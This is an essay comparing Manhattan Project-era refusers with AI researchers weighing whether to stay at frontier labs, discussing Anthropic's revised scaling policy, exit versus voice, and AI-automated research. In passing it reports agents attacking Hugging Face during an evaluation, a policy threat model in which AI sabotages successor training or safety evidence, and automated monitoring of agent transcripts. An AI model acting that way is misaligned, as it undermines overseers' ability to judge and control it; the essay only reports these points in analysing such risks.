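Writers choose moral examples after they know how things turned out. A scientist who refused work that later proved harmless or badly needed is seldom written about. Suppose a physicist had refused on principle to work on British radar in 1940. Nobody would now recommend him to AI researchers as a model, even if he had been as sincere as Rasetti and had given up just as much, because Britain might have lost the air war if enough others had done the same.

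The effect on what readers believe can be large. Let p be the share of all refusers who were right, a the chance that a refuser who was right becomes a well-known example, and b the same chance for one who was wrong. Then the share of well-known refusers who were right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 100 scientists refuse to do weapons research and half of them are right. One in five of those who were right becomes well known, but only one in fifty of those who were wrong. We then remember ten who were right and one who was wrong. Someone who had read about all eleven would conclude that refusers are right about 91 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 50. These numbers are made up, and no one knows the true ones. The example only shows that we can't learn how often refusing is the right decision from a list of admired refusers, however long it is.

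Luck also affects how we judge the individual cases. If the reports about Germany had been wrong and a German bomb had appeared in 1945, Rotblat would look reckless, even though his evidence and reasoning would have been the same.

It can be hard to tell whether a refuser was right, even in hindsight. The LessWrong profiles include Paul Berg, a biologist who in the early 1970s halted his plan to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria because the modified bacteria might spread and cause cancer. He then called for a temporary halt to such research, and scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. The epidemic they feared never came, perhaps because the precautions prevented it or perhaps because the danger had always been small. Berg has become an example of responsible science anyway, which suggests that people honour caution without first establishing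 that it was necessary.

The choice of examples also distorts the picture of those who stayed. These writers mostly contrast Rotblat with people who had regrets, such as Oppenheimer and Wilson. No one in the group discusses Bethe, who stayed, helped build the hydrogen bomb, and then did as much as almost any scientist to get a test ban. They also leave out Rabi, who kept advising Los Alamos and accepted the bombing of Hiroshima. A writer who wanted to defend staying at an AI company could make an equally appealing list of people like Bethe and Rabi, but it would be no better as evidence.

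The essay on mistaken races met a form of this objection when a critic questioned how much its few examples could prove. The essay also mentions cases where governments underestimated a rival, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. The writer conceded that the examples would be plainly inadequate as evidence of a general pattern, but had meant them as cautionary tales, so that someone about to join a race might first ask whether it was real.

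A fairer choice of examples would start with everyone who faced a decision, whether or not they became famous. Nielsen comes closest, because he includes Fuchs and Hall, who risked their lives for their convictions and, in his view, did great harm. But his four sketches leave out the scientists who thought carefully about the bomb, stayed, and still believed decades later that they had been right.

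## Where weapons research and AI capabilities work match and differ

The table gives short answers to the five questions for ten people and one group. It includes Bethe, who refused and then took part, because a list of refusers alone would mislead. It leaves out Kapitsa because his letters point to a quarrel about management.

| Who | What they were asked to do | Reason, and when they gave it | Cost | What happened to the project | What they did next |
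|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | Measure gamma rays for the atomic bomb | Germany had no bomb to deter; in print 40 years later | Accusation of spying | Bomb used in 1945 | Medical physics, Pugwash |
| Wiener | Send an old paper to a missile engineer | Would not help to bomb civilians; at once | Probably some of his career | Missile work continued | Physiology, warnings about automation |
| Meitner | Join the bomb project | Objected to the bomb; date and wording uncertain | Unknown | Bomb used in 1945 | Stayed in physics |
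| Rasetti | Join the Montreal Laboratory | Ethics, and dislike of large organisations; soon after the war | Salary and a prominent post | Bomb used in 1945 | Fossils and alpine flowers |
| Bethe | Help to design the hydrogen bomb | Opposed it in 1949–50, then joined | Later regret | Bomb built with his help | Worked for a test ban |
| Harry Ellsberg | Design a plant for hydrogen bomb material | The weapon and its waste; to his son in 1978 | Almost a year without a job | Plant built | Returned to his firm |
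| Parnas | Advise on missile-defence software | Nobody could trust it; at once | A well-paid advisory post | Panel carried on; full system never built | Kept criticising it |
| SDI pledge signers | Apply for research money | Programme was dangerous; at once | Little | Plenty of other applicants | Other research |
| Hinton | Part-time research at Google | Wanted to speak freely; at once | Little | Google continued | Warned the public |
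| Kokotajlo | Forecasting and governance at OpenAI | Lost confidence in the company; soon after leaving | Risked his shares, then kept them | OpenAI changed its exit terms and continued | Forecasts of AI |
| Coxon | Train models at Anthropic | The race was a bet with everyone's lives; at once | Shares he had not yet earned | No visible slowing | Campaigned for a slowdown |

Nearly every project continued regardless of who left. The weapons and AI cases differ more in what people knew and whether they could talk about it. Some of these differences make leaving an AI company easier to defend, while others favour staying.

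### Purpose

A bomb can destroy a city when it works as its makers intend, whereas the catastrophe that Coxon and Hubinger fear would come from an AI system doing something nobody wanted. A system that works as intended might help a chemist or write software. Deliberate misuse of AI, such as help with a biological weapon, is closer to the older cases of weapons research.

Capabilities work is easier to justify than weapons work because someone who declines to improve a general AI model gives up the good it might have done. A careful engineer can also make the model safer, whereas making a bomb more reliable makes it deadlier. Dario Amodei relies on this difference when he defends Anthropic's strategy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

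Rotblat's original reason for joining, deterrence, does not carry over to AI. A country can deter a nuclear attack by having a bomb, without using it. If the danger is that people lose control of an AI system, threats cannot prevent it, because it would be an accident. A careful company that builds the system first has to use its lead, for example to work out how to control the system or to persuade others to slow down.

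### When the harm happens

Many physicists at Los Alamos treated building the bomb and using it as separate decisions. The two were never fully separate, because building the bomb also helped to start an arms race. The distinction is a weaker defense for AI work, where some of the danger comes before a company sells anything. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation.

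Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes how an AI system could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. This could happen if AI companies rely heavily enough on their own systems. According to the policy, the risk is likely to appear first inside those companies.

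A researcher who plans to object just before release may therefore object too late, and so has reason to decide early. This does not mean that every training run today puts human survival at risk. METR had access to Anthropic's private data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. It also thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

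### One government or several companies

The Manhattan Project had one owner. If Roosevelt or Truman had cancelled it, nobody would have had an atomic bomb in 1945. A scientist who wanted to stop the bomb had very little chance of persuading the president, but persuading him would have been enough.

An Anthropic employee who persuaded Amodei to stop would have stopped only one company. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development that several countries could verify. It argued that a pause by one company alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Competition therefore makes both resigning and arguing inside a company less effective, and favours laws and agreements that cover everyone.

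Companies' competition for staff also gives AI employees some power that Los Alamos physicists lacked. They can take their skills to a rival or to an organisation like METR, whereas a physicist who preferred a more careful atomic bomb project had no other project to join. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible.

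### Known physics and disputed probabilities

Scientists at Los Alamos could not be sure the plutonium bomb would work until they tested it, but they knew roughly what it would do to a city if it worked. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. Two informed researchers can therefore look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions about staying, which makes it easier to respect people on both sides.

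Even a one in a thousand chance that AI kills eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, forty times the number who had died from the two atomic bombings by the end of 1945. This calculation is weak because anyone can get a frightening answer by multiplying an enormous harm by a guess. A researcher would also have to ask how much her own work adds to the risk, and how many people AI might save.

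Uncertainty also causes a practical problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes a "grey zone" in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

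A researcher who plans to leave only when the work is clearly dangerous could stay for years while its safety is uncertain, whereas one who plans to leave when nobody can show that the work is safe would leave at the start of that period. Parnas applied something like this stricter rule to missile-defence software, which he rejected because nobody could know beforehand that it would work. Researchers who never choose between the two rules will probably follow the lenient one, since it lets them put off a hard decision.

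### Secrecy, contracts and shares

Rotblat risked arrest if he told colleagues why he was leaving. AI researchers mostly risk losing money or being sued, and that risk has fallen since OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel the shares of people who criticised it. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy and to show regular staff its unredacted risk reports.

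So AI researchers who resign can tell other people why they left, which Rotblat could not do when he resigned. AI lab staff also have less excuse than most Los Alamos physicists had for not knowing what their leaders know.

Confidentiality still prevents outsiders from checking much of what insiders tell them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that sharing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would give rivals "a road map" for going faster. This worry is reasonable, but it means the public has to rely on trust for much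 of the important detail.

### Whether there is a race

AI companies have rivals, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos turned out to have none. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind.

This difference does the most to weaken Rotblat as a precedent for leaving. He left because he had no competitor, but Anthropic and OpenAI both have rivals. Still, having a rival is a weaker reason to stay than it seems. The rival might be no more dangerous than an employee's own company, and it might be going fast partly because that company is. Thezvi makes the second point about Anthropic, arguing that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, the company also encourages others to race.

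### "Someone less careful would lead otherwise"

Many people who stay at a frontier AI company have a condition for taking part, even if they don't call it that. They think the work is acceptable because someone less careful would lead the field without it. Rotblat's reasoning can be applied to them almost word for word:

1. Helping to make AI more capable is acceptable only because a less careful company would lead otherwise.
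2. If that stops being true, helping is no longer acceptable.
3. So the employee should find out whether it is still true, and leave if it isn't.

This condition is harder to check than Rotblat's because it combines several claims, and the argument fails if any one of them is false.

| What has to be true | What would show that it isn't |
|---|---|
| A less careful company could take the lead | Rivals accept a slowdown that outsiders can verify, or fall too far behind to matter |
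| The employer is more careful in ways that reduce the danger | Outside evaluators find its safeguards no better than its rivals', or it drops them when a rival releases a new model |
| The employer can stay at or near the front | It falls well behind despite its efforts |
| Its position makes the field safer | Rivals copy its speed but not its safeguards, and it never uses a lead to slow down |
| The employee's work helps with this more than it speeds up the race | Her methods soon spread to rivals and everyone moves faster |

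An employee would have to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough, for example by giving the company a year to show that it will accept a real delay for safety. Otherwise she can always explain away the latest disappointment. Rotblat stayed for months in case Germany found a shortcut. A less careful AI company is much easier to imagine than a German shortcut was, so the same caution could keep someone at work indefinitely.

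An AI researcher also depends on her employer for much of the evidence, as most Los Alamos scientists did. After reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the public one understated how much the company's research was accelerating. Independent evaluators are useful because an employee who hears only her company's account may get an overly favorable one.

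An employee whose first reason for taking the job no longer holds can stay without contradicting herself if she also expects AI to cure diseases. But she should ask whether she would have taken the job for the hope of those cures alone.

### Anthropic changes its pause commitment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company replaced that version on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

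Under Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model. For AI research, that means a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

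The company's promise to stop no longer covers the case where rivals are close and at least one of them is careless. An employee who stays because someone less careful would otherwise lead believes she is in that case.

On the favourable reading, the change follows from her own condition. If a pause would hand the lead to someone worse, keeping a promise to pause whatever rivals do would make things worse. Karnofsky says he pushed for the change for about a year, and that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admits that the company was responsible for giving people a different impression. He thought the old rules might soon have required protection against attacks by governments, which Anthropic could not have achieved in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. While the evidence remained inconclusive,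 he expected a pause by one company to look like a false alarm.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add relatively little to the risk from rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and a separate trust must approve the report.

On an unfavourable reading, the old promise to pause mattered because it would have applied when stopping was hard, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. The company wrote that the situation in which careful developers stop and careless ones overtake them "has not yet arisen". thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates the honesty but says the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. An employee who saw the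 pause commitment as proof that her company was different now has less reason to think so.

Both readings can be right because they concern different conditions. After the change, the condition no longer holds for anyone who joined because Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe, but the change doesn't show that a less careful company would no longer lead. An employee who can't remember which condition she relied on will find it easy to pick the one that still holds.

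On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although no safety incident had forced it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he also introduced a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

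If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half the company's lead. The company had not promised to do this, which supports the favourable reading. It can also end the delay whenever it likes. Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, so employees will soon see again how much a voluntary delay depends on what rivals are doing.

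### The case for staying

Someone who is unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it from within. These options are usually called exit and voice, the names the economist Albert Hirschman gave them in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice usually works better if the organisation believes the person might leave. But if the people who care most leave quickly, the organisation loses their voice and can decline faster.

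Hirschman also saw that people can't fully escape an organisation whose product affects everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company because it might kill everyone is in as much danger as before and has less influence over the people creating that danger.

People who stay can achieve things that outsiders can't. Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic. To stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, the company had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who could be exempt, and get partner companies to use the same rules. Much of this work was persuading and coordinating many busy colleagues with other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become so good at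 this kind of protection without something like its policy.

People who stay in capabilities work may also be able to move to safety or security work later. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from teams that trained and ran its models, and was moving more than 100 others during the delay, including senior technical leaders. The company could transfer them quickly because they already worked there and knew its systems. If they had all resigned on principle in the summer, the company would have had fewer skilled people to transfer in the autumn.

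A person who stays can also leave later, when she knows more or when her departure would attract more attention, but someone who resigns may not be able to get her job back. She also doesn't have to believe that the company will solve the whole problem. Karnofsky looks for whatever reduces the risk a little, and rejects the view that we will have either dramatically better safety or almost certain disaster. On that view, a worried employee who prevents one careless decision has done something worthwhile, even if the company later makes others.

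These are good reasons, and some of the people who act on them may do more for safety than anyone who resigns. They are strongest for people who have influence and use it. A pretraining researcher who worries in private and does her usual job contributes to the danger every day, and nobody hears her concerns. Hirschman noticed a subtler problem among officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could listen politely without changing anything. An employee who has objected to five launches and then helped with all five may be in the same position.

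The chance to leave later also has value only if an employee would take it, and pay, friendships and unvested shares make leaving harder with time. An employee who wants some influence could tell her managers what would make her resign. This would give them a reason to listen and make it more embarrassing for her to stay if those conditions were met.

### The protests of 1945

Several Manhattan Project scientists voiced concerns within the project. At Los Alamos, one of Robert Wilson's meetings was on "The impact of the gadget on civilization". Oppenheimer attended most of the discussions and argued that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat, because the world had to see how terrible the bomb was before it would find a way to control it. Lamperti reports that Wilson accepted this, but often argued with Oppenheimer afterwards that they should first demonstrate the bomb in an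 uninhabited place. Wilson was intensely depressed when he heard about Hiroshima.

In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government what is now known as the Franck Report. The report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to other countries before using it on Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely and an agreement on control harder to reach. But four senior scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

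In July Szilard organised a petition to Truman, which 70 scientists signed. They reminded him that they had begun the work to defend the country against Germany. They asked him to take the decision personally and not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. They also warned that if rival powers were free to own such weapons, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Lamperti concludes that the scientists who opposed using the bomb on cities had no influence on the decision.

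The scientists' requests failed partly because by July 1945 the government had almost everything it needed from them, and partly because secrecy kept them from taking their case to newspapers or Congress. They also did not threaten to stop work if their requests were refused. Wilson recalled that "nobody slowed up a bit" after the German surrender. Perhaps a threat would have failed too, but Groves needed the physicists at Los Alamos much more in 1944 than in the summer of 1945.

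Oppenheimer's part in this complicates the advice that thoughtful people should stay on a project to influence it. He was the most influential scientist on the project, and he listened to Wilson's doubts but used his influence to keep the work going. People who stay in an organisation to influence it may find that their own views change, or that a more persuasive colleague wants the opposite.

After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Manhattan Project scientists organised the groups that became the Federation of American Scientists. Governments never agreed to the international control they wanted. But having worked on the bomb gave these scientists more public authority than critics who had not, though this benefit came too late to help the people of the two cities.

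AI employees who speak up have better prospects than the weapons scientists did. They can speak publicly and earlier, and many of their chief executives say they share the concern. But the government can still reject their requests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Amodei called for government regulation in September, President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. An employee who persuades only her chief executive still hasn't persuaded the president, who could bind every company.

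### When AI does the research

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If AI can do the work, a company may need its researchers less, and their refusal to do it might matter less.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the figure on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it does everything without a person. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated the shares from Slack messages and other internal records, and found no area of its research that had reached AL5.

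A quarter of the measured work may not be a quarter of the hours or the difficulty, and somebody still has to choose the tasks and check the results, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26 per cent of its researchers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries its own risks. The rise from under 1 per cent is probably more informative than the exact level, if Anthropic used the same method both times.

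METR reached a similar conclusion in an outside assessment. It found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and that most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant.

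Whether this makes a refusal matter less depends on what limits the research. Suppose a company has n researchers who each work T hours a year, and each research result takes h hours of human time. If human time is the only limit, the company produces nT/h results a year, and loses T/h of them when one researcher leaves and nobody replaces her.

As long as human time limits output, automation increases the amount of research lost when one researcher refuses to work. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year, and each result takes 600 hours of human time. The company produces 300 results a year, and one departure means three fewer. If AI halves the human time needed, the company produces 600 results, and one departure means six fewer, though that is still one per cent of the total.

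Now suppose the company has enough computing power for only 400 results a year. At 300 hours each, these require 120,000 hours of human work, or the work of about 67 researchers. The other 33 could leave without reducing the company's output. Once something other than people limits the work, a refusal can therefore lose its effect, even long before AI reaches full autonomy.

It isn't clear which of these is closer to the truth. The Next Web reported in June that human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was writing so much of it. On the other hand, employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's overall progress had only about doubled. Those answers came from informal polls about a recent model, so they may be too high, and the comparison is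 rough. But the gap could also mean that something besides staff time, such as computing power, is already limiting the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress, though one could still slow it.

If companies come to need fewer researchers, researchers will also lose bargaining power. A threat by half the staff to stop work would be serious today, but might be a minor inconvenience once AI could do the work without them. Anyone who hopes to use such a threat therefore has a reason to act sooner, though the warning signs that would persuade colleagues may only appear later. The scientists of 1945 had the same problem, and most of them waited until the bomb was nearly finished.

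The effect on safety staff may be the opposite. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. If one of those reviewers resigned and her replacement was less attentive, the company might lose very little research but miss a serious case.
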